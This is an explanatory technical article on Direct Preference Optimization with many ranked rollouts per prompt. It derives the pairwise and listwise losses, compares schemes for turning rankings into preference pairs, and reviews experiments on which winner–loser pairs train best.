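# Direct Preference Optimization with Many Rollouts per Prompt

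## How DPO works and where ranked rollouts come from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a grader preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get a result that developers had until then reached by reinforcement learning. DPO spread quickly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons, but developers keep using DPO because it is simple and lets them iterate fast.

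DPO works on two responses at a time, but developers often have many more. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from a model for a prompt, and *K* is the number of rollouts per prompt. Commonly, a grader ranks the K rollouts, and the developer then splits the ranking into *preference pairs*, each with a winner and a loser. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pairs*, a paper from Amazon, that splitting the ranking this way does harm. Evaluating their argument requires some knowledge of the DPO loss, the probability models behind it, and the graders that supply the rankings.

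### From human feedback to a loss on pairs

DPO shortens reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good responses. The model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and the developer trains a separate network, the *reward model*, to give higher numbers to preferred responses. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. Without the penalty, the language model may also come to produce only a few high-reward answers. The whole procedure takes a lot of compute, partly because proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that most early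 projects used, needs four large networks and fresh samples throughout training.

The derivation of DPO starts from the objective of that last stage. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that a model gives to the response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the *reference policy*, a frozen model that is usually the one training starts from, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward. RLHF looks for the model that solves

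$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference policy.

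This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from $\pi$, so they can share one expectation, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization, for each prompt, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

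$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best model is therefore $\pi^{*}$, the reference policy with good responses scaled up. Adding $\beta$ to a response's reward multiplies its probability relative to other responses by $e\approx 2.72$.

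The formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward is a log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and the troublesome term disappears:

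$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

A difference of rewards is all that the usual model of preferences needs. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The *Bradley-Terry model* is the assumption that a grader prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

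where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives near certainty.

It remains to put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum $\pi^{*}$. Define the *score* of a response as $s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the *margin* between two responses to one prompt as the difference of their scores. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model then means minimizing, over all pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the average of

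$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is an ordinary classification loss. It needs no reward network and, once the pairs exist, no sampling. The score still acts as a reward function. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to the log-ratio of some model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal model, so the substitution loses no generality. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) make the same point in statistical terms in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*: comparisons can identify differences in reward within a prompt, but not its absolute level.

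The gradient shows what one training step does. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor in front of it lies between 0 and $\beta$. It is close to $\beta$ when the current scores put the loser far ahead and shrinks toward zero as the winner's lead grows, so pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

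### One pair in numbers

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a pair has these log-probabilities, each a sum over the tokens of a response.

| Response | Trained model | Reference policy | Log-ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −116 | −120 | +4 | +0.4 |
| Loser | −114 | −110 | −4 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The implied probability that a grader prefers the winner is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference policy are the same, so every score is zero, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The gradient weight falls from 0.5β at the start of training to 0.31β at a margin of 0.8.

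In this example, the trained model still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner, by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$. The pair counts as correctly ordered because DPO measures change relative to the reference policy, which heavily favoured the loser. The loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. If both of the trained model's log-probabilities were 10 lower, at −126 and −124, the scores would be −0.6 and −1.4. The margin would still be 0.8 and the loss would still be 0.37, but the winner would be less probable than it was before training.

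The loss depends strongly on $\beta$. The log-ratios in the table differ by 8. With $\beta=0.5$, the margin is 4 and the loss is about 0.02, so it can fall little further. With $\beta=0.002$, the margin is 0.016 and the loss is 0.685, barely below its starting value. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 on APPS (programming problems), 0.002 on MATH (competition mathematics problems), and 0.05 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

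### From pairs to whole rankings

The Bradley-Terry model covers two responses. Its extension to K responses is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The grader picks the best response from all K, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. If $y_1$ is ranked first and $y_K$ last, the probability of the whole ranking is

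$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}.$$

When $K=2$, the product has two factors. The factor for $k=2$ equals 1 because only one response remains. The factor for $k=1$ is $\exp r(x,y_1)/\big(\exp r(x,y_1)+\exp r(x,y_2)\big)$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability.

The substitution that produced DPO also works here. Every exponential in a factor's numerator and denominator contains the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, so the term cancels in each factor and scores can replace rewards. The negative logarithm of the result is a *listwise loss*, a loss computed on a whole ranked group at once. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in an appendix to the original DPO paper. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same loss and shows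 that it reduces exactly to pairwise DPO at K = 2. Lambert observes that developers use the Plackett-Luce form far less than the pairwise one.

A Plackett-Luce model and a Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards give the same probability to every pairwise comparison. For example, with K = 3, responses A, B and C might have scores 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Under Plackett-Luce, A comes first with probability about 0.472, and B then beats C with probability about 0.599, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.28, compared with one in six if all scores were equal. A ranks above C if A comes first (0.472), or if B comes first and A then beats C (0.316 × 0.690 = 0.218). The total is 0.690, which is σ(0.8), the Bradley-Terry probability for a margin of 0.8.

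### Who or what ranks the rollouts

Han and colleagues describe the usual way to collect human preferences, which is to sample a small number K of responses per prompt from the starting model and have people label either one pair or all the pairs. Human labels are expensive, which used to keep K small. Automatic graders allow a larger K, and they differ in the kind of ranking they produce. A *strict order* places every response above or below every other. A *tie* occurs when the grader gives two responses the same score. A *cycle* is a set of comparisons that no ranking can satisfy, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

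| Grader | Output | Strict order | Ties | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ranking a list | An ordering of K responses | Yes, if the form demands it | If the form allows them | No |
| People judging pairs | A choice for each pair | Only if the choices agree | If the form allows them | Possible |
| Reward model | A real number for each response | Almost always | Rare | No |
| Language-model judge, by pairs | A verdict for each pair | Only if the verdicts agree | Common option | Possible |
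| Language-model judge, by ratings | A mark for each response | Seldom | Frequent | No |
| Verifier | Pass or fail, or a fraction of tests | Seldom | Frequent | No |

The pattern in the last column arises because numbers are ordered, so a grader that gives each response a single number cannot produce a cycle, even if the numbers are inaccurate. Cycles can arise only when comparisons are made separately or when lists are pooled from several people who disagree. They can occur even when the grader isn't confused. For example, if three responses are equally good and an independent coin toss decides each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, although the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

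Human rankings of whole lists go back to early RLHF. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which Lambert notes gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 to 36 per prompt. Other projects collect ratings on a scale, for instance from 1 to 5, where six or more responses must produce at least one tie. Strict human rankings may also be wrong even when the prompt and responses are not in doubt, and Wu and colleagues list annotator inconsistency, near-ties and the loss of information in rank labels among the reasons.

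A reward model scores each response on its own, so a developer gets a ranking by sorting the scores. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the order from best to worst is first, third, second, fourth. Scoring takes little enough compute that projects using rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring responses, commonly draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The strict order is partly an artefact of sorting. Responses scoring 0.701 and 0.700 are still ranked one above the other, and once the scores are discarded, that comparison looks the same as one between 0.7 and 0.2. Wu and colleagues list reward-model noise as one source of unreliable rankings in this setting.

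A prompted language model can judge responses in place of an annotator. The prompt for MT-Bench, a chat evaluation that Lambert reproduces, presents a question and two answers and offers three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. It also instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which are known to distort verdicts. Setting the sampling temperature to zero reduces the variance of the verdicts but does not rule out cycles, because a perfectly repeatable judge can still weigh length in one pair and accuracy in the next. Researchers have measured how often judges produce such cycles. Judges can also rate responses one at a time. Most of the popular datasets for DPO now use the preferences of a strong model that rates other models' outputs.

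A *verifier* is a program that grades a response, for instance by matching an answer or running tests. Verifiers suit mathematics and code, but they produce many ties. On GSM8K the grade is binary, so if 3 of 8 rollouts are correct, 15 of the 28 possible pairs have a winner and 13 are ties. If all 8 are correct, or none, there is no pair to train on. Programming tests allow finer grades. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the 8 rollouts for an APPS problem passed 100, 100, 60, 60, 60, 0, 0 and 0 per cent of the tests, which gives three levels, 21 ordered pairs and 7 ties. Two programs at 60 per cent may have passed different tests, in which case calling them equal is a convention. Even with these finer grades, most problems in their sample produced only one or two levels. Liu and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts for each of 400 APPS problems from an untrained starting model, and only 17.8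 per cent of the problems produced three or more levels.

### The charge against pairs

Liu and colleagues argue that splitting such a group of rollouts into independent pairs "discards transitivity, introduces redundant or conflicting supervision, and can lead to unstable ...". A ranking of K responses produces a number of training pairs that grows with the square of K, and DPO treats each pair as a separate constraint. Liu and colleagues instead propose GraphDPO, a loss defined on the graph of preferences among a prompt's rollouts.

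1. Pairwise training discards transitivity, the property that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. On this view a ranking contains structure that a bag of separate pairs has lost.
2. The pairs supply redundant or conflicting supervision: some repeat what others already imply, or pull the model in incompatible directions.
3. Training on such pairs can make optimization unstable.

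These claims are independent of each other, so the following sections test them one by one, using derivations, worked examples and experiments.

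## Ways to turn a ranking into pairs

A ranking of K responses without ties implies K(K−1)/2 pairs, and a developer can train on all of them, just one, or some number in between. The choice determines which responses affect training and how far apart in quality the winner and the loser are. Using only one pair per prompt also avoids part of the criticism of pairwise training, that pairs from the same prompt can repeat or contradict each other.

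### Five schemes on one ranking

Suppose a grader ranks four responses, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. In the *comparison graph*, each response is a point and each training pair is a line between two points. The graph's shape depends on the extraction scheme.

Best-versus-worst DPO uses only the pair A–D, so the graph has one line, and B and C are unused. With K = 8, six of the eight responses are unused.

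Best-versus-rest DPO pairs the top response with each of the others. If four responses are ranked A to D from best to worst, the pairs are A–B, A–C and A–D. Every response is used, but the loss doesn't compare B, C and D with one another, so a nearly correct answer and a hopeless one are both labelled only as worse than A.

Adjacent-pairs DPO pairs neighbours in the ranking (A–B, B–C and C–D), so the graph is a chain. Each middle response appears twice, once as a loser and once as a winner.

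All-pairs DPO trains on every possible pair of a prompt's K responses, which gives 6 pairs for K = 4 and 28 for K = 8. At K = 8, a trainer that handles each pair separately processes 56 responses, although the prompt has only eight.

A developer can also draw pairs at random and label them from the ranking. A single random pair omits as many responses as best-versus-worst does, though the omitted ranks vary from prompt to prompt. Drawing more pairs does not guarantee that they connect all the responses in one graph. With K = 4, three different random pairs connect all four responses with probability 0.8 and otherwise form a triangle that leaves one response out. With K = 8, seven different random pairs connect all eight responses with probability about 0.22.

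| Scheme | Pairs at K = 4 | Pairs at K = 8 | Responses in no pair at K = 8 | Net push on A, B, C, D at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst | 1 | 1 | 6 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
| Best versus rest | 3 | 7 | 0 | +3, −1, −1, −1 |
| Adjacent pairs | 3 | 7 | 0 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |
| All pairs | 6 | 28 | 0 | +3, +1, −1, −3 |
| One random pair | 1 | 1 | 6 | +1 and −1 on the two drawn |

The last column follows from the DPO gradient, which gives every pair the same weight, β/2, at the start of training. Over all the pairs for one prompt, the net push on a response is the number of pairs it wins minus the number it loses, all multiplied by β/2.

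A response can therefore appear in pairs without getting a training signal. In the chain, B wins one pair and loses one, and the two gradient terms cancel. If a prompt's adjacent pairs all fall in the same batch, their summed gradient at the first step equals the gradient of the single pair A–D. B and C start to move only after A has pulled ahead of B and D has dropped behind C, which shrinks the weights on A–B and C–D. The weight on B–C stays near β/2, so B begins to rise and C to fall. With K = 8, this process has to spread inward from both ends of the ranking.

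A response's probability can change even if the loss doesn't directly raise or lower it, because all responses share the model's parameters. The schemes also need a rule for ties, because "best" and "worst" are ambiguous when several rollouts share first or last place, as often happens with a verifier.

### A star against a chain

The star and the chain use the same number of pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of which pairs a developer picks. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, October 2024) made that comparison, starting from 10,795 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, wrote eight more solutions per problem by continuing the correct one from an intermediate step. ChatGPT scored each solution from −100 to 100, using the correct solution as a reference. The two original and eight new solutions make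 K = 10, so the star and the chain both give nine pairs per problem.

Liao and colleagues trained two models for one epoch on each set of pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks (MATH, SVAMP, ASDiv and GSM-Plus).

| Training data | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.23 | 69.48 |
| A single pair per problem | 50.89 | 71.92 |
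| Adjacent pairs | 51.63 | 72.11 |
| Best versus rest | 53.27 | 72.68 |

The star beat the chain by 1.64 points on Qwen2 and by 0.57 on DeepSeekMath. The table gives only one figure per benchmark, but Liao and colleagues ran their own method 20 times in another experiment, and the standard errors from those runs imply that a single run's average varies by a few tenths of a point. The gap on Qwen2 is well outside that range, but we can be less confident in the smaller gap on DeepSeekMath.

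It is harder to tell how much of either scheme's gain over a single pair came from the choice of pairs, because nine pairs per problem also mean nine times as many training examples in the epoch. The advantage of the chain of adjacent pairs is small in any case. On Qwen2, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the single-pair result from 50.89 to 51.78, a larger gain than switching to the chain produced. On DeepSeekMath, the chain did slightly worse than the single pair on two of the four benchmarks.

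The experiment has no reliable result for training on all pairs. *TPO* separately compares ranking losses, including a pairwise logistic loss, which would amount to all-pairs DPO on a full ranking. However, seven of the eight benchmark scores for this loss match the best-versus-rest scores to the hundredth of a point, and the eighth differs by 0.1. Two different training sets would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so these scores probably come from the best-versus-rest runs.

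The spread of the scores is one likely reason for the chain's weakness. Liao and colleagues observe that ChatGPT tended to give either high or low scores, so most neighbours in a ranking of ten had almost the same score. Many of the chain's pairs therefore contrast two good solutions or two bad ones, which ChatGPT could easily have ranked the other way.

### How far apart the winner and the loser should be

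Best-versus-worst selection always takes the largest gap in quality, and a reward model makes it easy to widen that gap by sampling more responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (February 2025) reported that beyond some point, sampling more responses reduced the benefit of training. They sampled responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, scored them with a reward model and trained on the best and the worst. They then measured the share of answers that a judge preferred to a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, with a correction for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 23.8 per cent before training. After training, it won 45.2 per cent with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

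Xiao and colleagues tested which end of the ranking was responsible by drawing 200 samples per prompt and marking seven points on the distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ either side of the mean. They trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 trained models. The best loser was usually the response near μ − 2σ, and the best winner was the response near μ + 2σ or the maximum. All 84 models improved on their starting models.

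A smaller run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt shows the pattern in numbers. The entries are length-corrected win rates in per cent.

| Loser | Winner: maximum | Winner: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Minimum | 42.0 | 39.4 |

When the winner is the maximum, any loser between the mean μ and μ − 2σ gives nearly the same result. Performance drops when the loser is the minimum or is almost as good as the winner, and avoiding these two extremes seems to matter more than choosing exactly μ − 2σ.

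This also explains why best-versus-worst selection gets better and then worse as the number of samples grows. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 5 samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 20 is 1.9 below, the worst of 60 is 2.3 below and the worst of 400 is about 3 below. With more samples, the loser therefore passes through the productive range and then falls below it. The win rate peaked at 20 samples, where the expected loser is close to μ − 2σ.

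It is less clear why using the lowest-reward response as the loser does harm. Xiao and colleagues argue that a very large reward gap saturates the loss, leaving little gradient. But their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss in place of the trained model's own scores, which start at zero for every pair regardless of the reward gap. A more cautious explanation is that the worst of 400 responses often fails obviously, and a model can learn to avoid such failures without learning what separates a good answer from an average one. The training curves fit this explanation. Among six datasets that all used the highest-reward response as the winner, the one that used the lowest-reward response as the loser led to the lowest training loss but not the best model.

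Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the winner from all the samples and the loser from a random five. With 400 samples, this gave 49.1 per cent, compared with 42.0 for best versus worst. The gain from the extra sampling is modest, though. Best versus worst of five reached 45.2 in their own runs, and they cite 48.2 from earlier work that used five samples on the same model. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) later tried choosing the winner from a larger number of samples for difficult prompts, but this did not improve the AlpacaEval 2 results of the Tülu 3 model they trained.

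Two other experiments support the idea that a moderate gap between winner and loser works best. Liao and colleagues kept a correct solution as the winner and varied the loser, using incorrect solutions with average marks of 7, 56, 75 and 86. Accuracy on two benchmarks was highest with losers of moderate quality. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic metric, and trained on the best and the worst. They then added, for each sentence, the two non-identical translations whose scores were closest. These two must be neighbours in the ranking, so the added pair is the tightest link of the chain. Adding these pairs lowered translation quality at nearly every level of divergence from the reference policy. All-pairs DPO also includes these links, but they make up a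 smaller share of its pairs.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

All these selection rules require every response to have a score already. When people supply the labels, a developer has to choose which pairs to show them without knowing which response is best. Han and colleagues work out which pairs are worth labeling in this case. They propose sampling more responses than people could label, then selecting pairs by a criterion that requires no labels.

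The criterion combines two matrices. For a pair $e$, let $g(e)$ be the gradient of its margin with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how the margin responds to a small change in each parameter. If $D$ is the distribution from which the developer draws pairs, the information those pairs carry is

$$\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big[g(e)\,g(e)^{\top}\big].$$

The other matrix, $I$, is the Fisher information of the model. It measures how strongly a change in each direction of parameter space alters the probabilities of responses. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\hat\pi_n$ be the model that DPO produces from $n$ labelled pairs. Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for large enough $n$,

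$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi_n)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma_D$ on the directions that comparisons can identify. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over possible true parameters, for any method that learns from the same pairs. The trace therefore captures what the choice of pairs contributes, up to constants. The inverse of $\Sigma_D$ is large in directions that the pairs hardly test, where the estimation error will be large, and $I$ weights each error by its effect on the model's behaviour. The best selection of pairs minimizes the trace.

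In the simplest case, each response has its own parameter, and $\Sigma_D$ depends only on the comparison graph. It is proportional to the graph's *Laplacian*, the matrix with each response's total share of comparisons on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's share off the diagonal. If the K responses are equally probable and the labels are spread evenly over the lines of the graph, the trace takes the following values, up to a factor that is the same for every graph with the same K.

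| Shape of the graph | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Star | 6.75 | 42.9 |
| Chain | 7.5 | 73.5 |
| One line | No finite error bound | No finite error bound |

The bound is the trace divided by $n$, so a chain of eight responses needs three times as many labels as the complete graph to reach the same bound. Comparing the two ends of the chain requires adding up seven estimates, along with their errors. A single line between A and D leaves the graph disconnected, so no number of labels on that pair can show where B and C rank.

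These values apply to comparisons that people label separately. The 28 pairs from one ranking of eight are not 28 independent labels (discussed in a later section), so the values do not show that all-pairs DPO extracts three times as much information from an existing ranking. The last row also does not mean that best-versus-worst DPO must fail. A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so a comparison on one prompt carries information about similar responses to other prompts. The theory then requires that the pairs across the whole dataset differ in enough ways to test every relevant direction, and one pair from each of many thousands of prompts may well do that.

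The ideal selection depends on the optimal model, which isn't available before training. Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead and show that this reduces efficiency by at most a bounded factor. In simulations with known rewards, this substitute performed almost as well as the ideal selection and better than drawing pairs uniformly. A rule that favoured the responses most probable under the reference policy did poorly.

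They also tested the method on language models. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The model generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the criterion selected one of the 28 possible pairs. The baseline was the first two responses generated, in effect a random pair. Over 80 repetitions, the selected pairs gave higher reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. In a second test, with two responses for each of 1,000 prompts, the criterion selected 175 prompts to label and again did better than taking the first 175.

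The largest experiment used Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Han and colleagues selected half or 60 per cent of its 160,800 pairs and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on them. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. At all three sampling temperatures, the model trained on selected pairs won more often than one trained on the same number of pairs taken in order.

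Only the test with eight responses per prompt directly addresses how to turn a group of rollouts into pairs, and its baseline was weak. It shows that an informed choice beats an arbitrary one when no scores exist, but it does not compare the criterion with best versus rest or any other rule that uses a ranking. The Anthropic-HH experiment selected from existing pairs, so it concerns which examples to keep. That choice can also matter a good deal. In the paper on prompt difficulty, Xiao and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model on the quarter of prompts with the lowest average reward. Its win rate was 24.2 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent after training on an equal number of easier prompts. The difference nearly vanished with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model.

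### What developers have done

The developers of two large open-weight model families in 2024 used few of the pairs available to them. According to Chen and colleagues, who draw on the developers' reports, the Qwen2 team sampled several responses from the current model and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred, which is best-versus-worst DPO. Meta's Llama 3 team kept pairs in which the chosen response was labeled better or significantly better, and discarded pairs whose responses were similar in quality. Chen and colleagues consider discarding these pairs wasteful because the judgments were expensive to collect, but their own translation results explain why developers did it. In research, too, Xiao and colleagues still used the best and worst of five samples by default in their October 2025 paper on prompt difficulty, even though *Finding the Sweet Spot* had documented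 the limits of best-versus-worst selection at larger sample sizes.

Liu and colleagues' criticism of pairwise training therefore applies to some recipes more than others. A recipe like Qwen2's produces no redundant or conflicting pairs within a prompt, but it discards responses. Redundancy and conflict become possible when a developer trains on several pairs per prompt, and all-pairs DPO is the most prone to both.

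## What pairwise training keeps and loses of transitivity

Liu and colleagues claim that pairwise training discards transitivity, which could mean three things. The first is that the trained model can have circular preferences, which is impossible. The second is that the training pairs lack comparisons that the ranking implied, which depends on how the developer extracts the pairs. The third is that the loss doesn't account for the fact that a prompt's pairs all come from one ranking. This is true, but the effects are statistical.

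### The trained model cannot have circular preferences

DPO gives every response to a prompt a single score, and the model's implied preference between two responses depends only on which score is higher. If $s_A>s_B$ and $s_B>s_C$, then $s_A>s_C$, because the scores are real numbers. Equivalently, the margins around any circle sum to zero,

$$(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)+(s_C-s_A)=0,$$

so they cannot all be positive.

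The preferences implied by the scores are transitive at every step of training, even when the training pairs contradict each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores also determine how strong each preference is. If the model gives A a 70 per cent chance of beating B, and B a 70 per cent chance of beating C, the odds are 7 to 3 each time. The odds multiply, so A beats C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. Training only on A–B and B–C therefore also sets the preference between A and C.

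A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, used a judge that instead takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the winner, so its verdicts on three pairs can form a cycle. The survey *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019) draws the same distinction between learning a preference relation and learning a utility function, which assigns a number to each object and so "enforces transitivity on the predicted rankings". DPO and GraphDPO both learn a utility function and use the same score, so they do not differ on this point.

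### Which comparisons remain in the data

The *transitive closure* of a set of comparisons is that set plus every comparison that follows from it by transitivity. Comparing the closure of the training pairs with the original ranking shows what an extraction scheme has lost. A strict ranking of eight responses contains 28 comparisons and is one of 40,320 possible orderings.

| Scheme at K = 8 | Training pairs | Pairs in the closure | Orderings consistent with the pairs |
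|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus worst | 1 | 1 | 20,160 |
| Best versus rest | 7 | 7 | 5,040 |
| Adjacent pairs | 7 | 28 | 1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 28 | 1 |

With eight responses per prompt, best-versus-worst DPO keeps only one of the 28 pairwise comparisons. That pair rules out half of the possible orderings and leaves the six middle responses unordered. Best-versus-rest DPO keeps the seven comparisons that identify the best response but loses the other 21. In both cases, the developer has dropped ranking information that no pairwise or listwise loss could recover from the remaining pairs.

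The lost comparisons may not matter much. For each prompt, Zhao and colleagues took four responses from UltraFeedback and five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, scored all nine with a reward model, and kept eight: the two best, the two worst and four others. They then trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B on these groups. Training on best versus rest produced better answers than best versus worst, but they found no significant further gain from training on all pairs, which adds the 21 comparisons among the non-winners. Their losses average over a prompt's pairs, so a scheme with more pairs does not give the prompt more weight.

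Training on adjacent pairs preserves the whole ranking with a quarter of the pairs, provided that the model fits each of them. Suppose four responses are ranked from A (best) to D (worst), and a model trained on A–B, B–C and C–D has margins of 0.5, −0.9 and 0.3. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, but the margin between A and D is the sum, −0.1, so the best response scores below the worst. All-pairs DPO would include a separate loss on A–D that directly penalizes this error.

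Training on adjacent pairs orders the best and worst responses more reliably than this example suggests. The DPO loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss over the chain is at least as large as the loss at the average margin. For four responses, the average margin is $(s_A-s_D)/3$. If a prompt's average loss has fallen below log 2, its value before training, then the average margin is positive and the best response, A, scores above the worst, D, even if some neighbours are still in the wrong order.

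Ties can prevent transitivity from recovering a comparison. In the earlier APPS example, two programs passed all the tests, three passed 60 per cent and three passed none. Suppose one pair ranks a perfect program above a 60-per-cent program, and another ranks a different 60-per-cent program above a failing one. Together they do not imply that the perfect program beats the failing one, because that step needs the tie between the two middle programs, and DPO pairs do not record ties. The smallest set of pairs whose transitive closure contains all 21 comparisons has 15 pairs, which link every program to every program one level down. With a verifier, a developer who keeps only one pair between each two neighbouring levels can therefore lose implied comparisons even though every level appears in the data.

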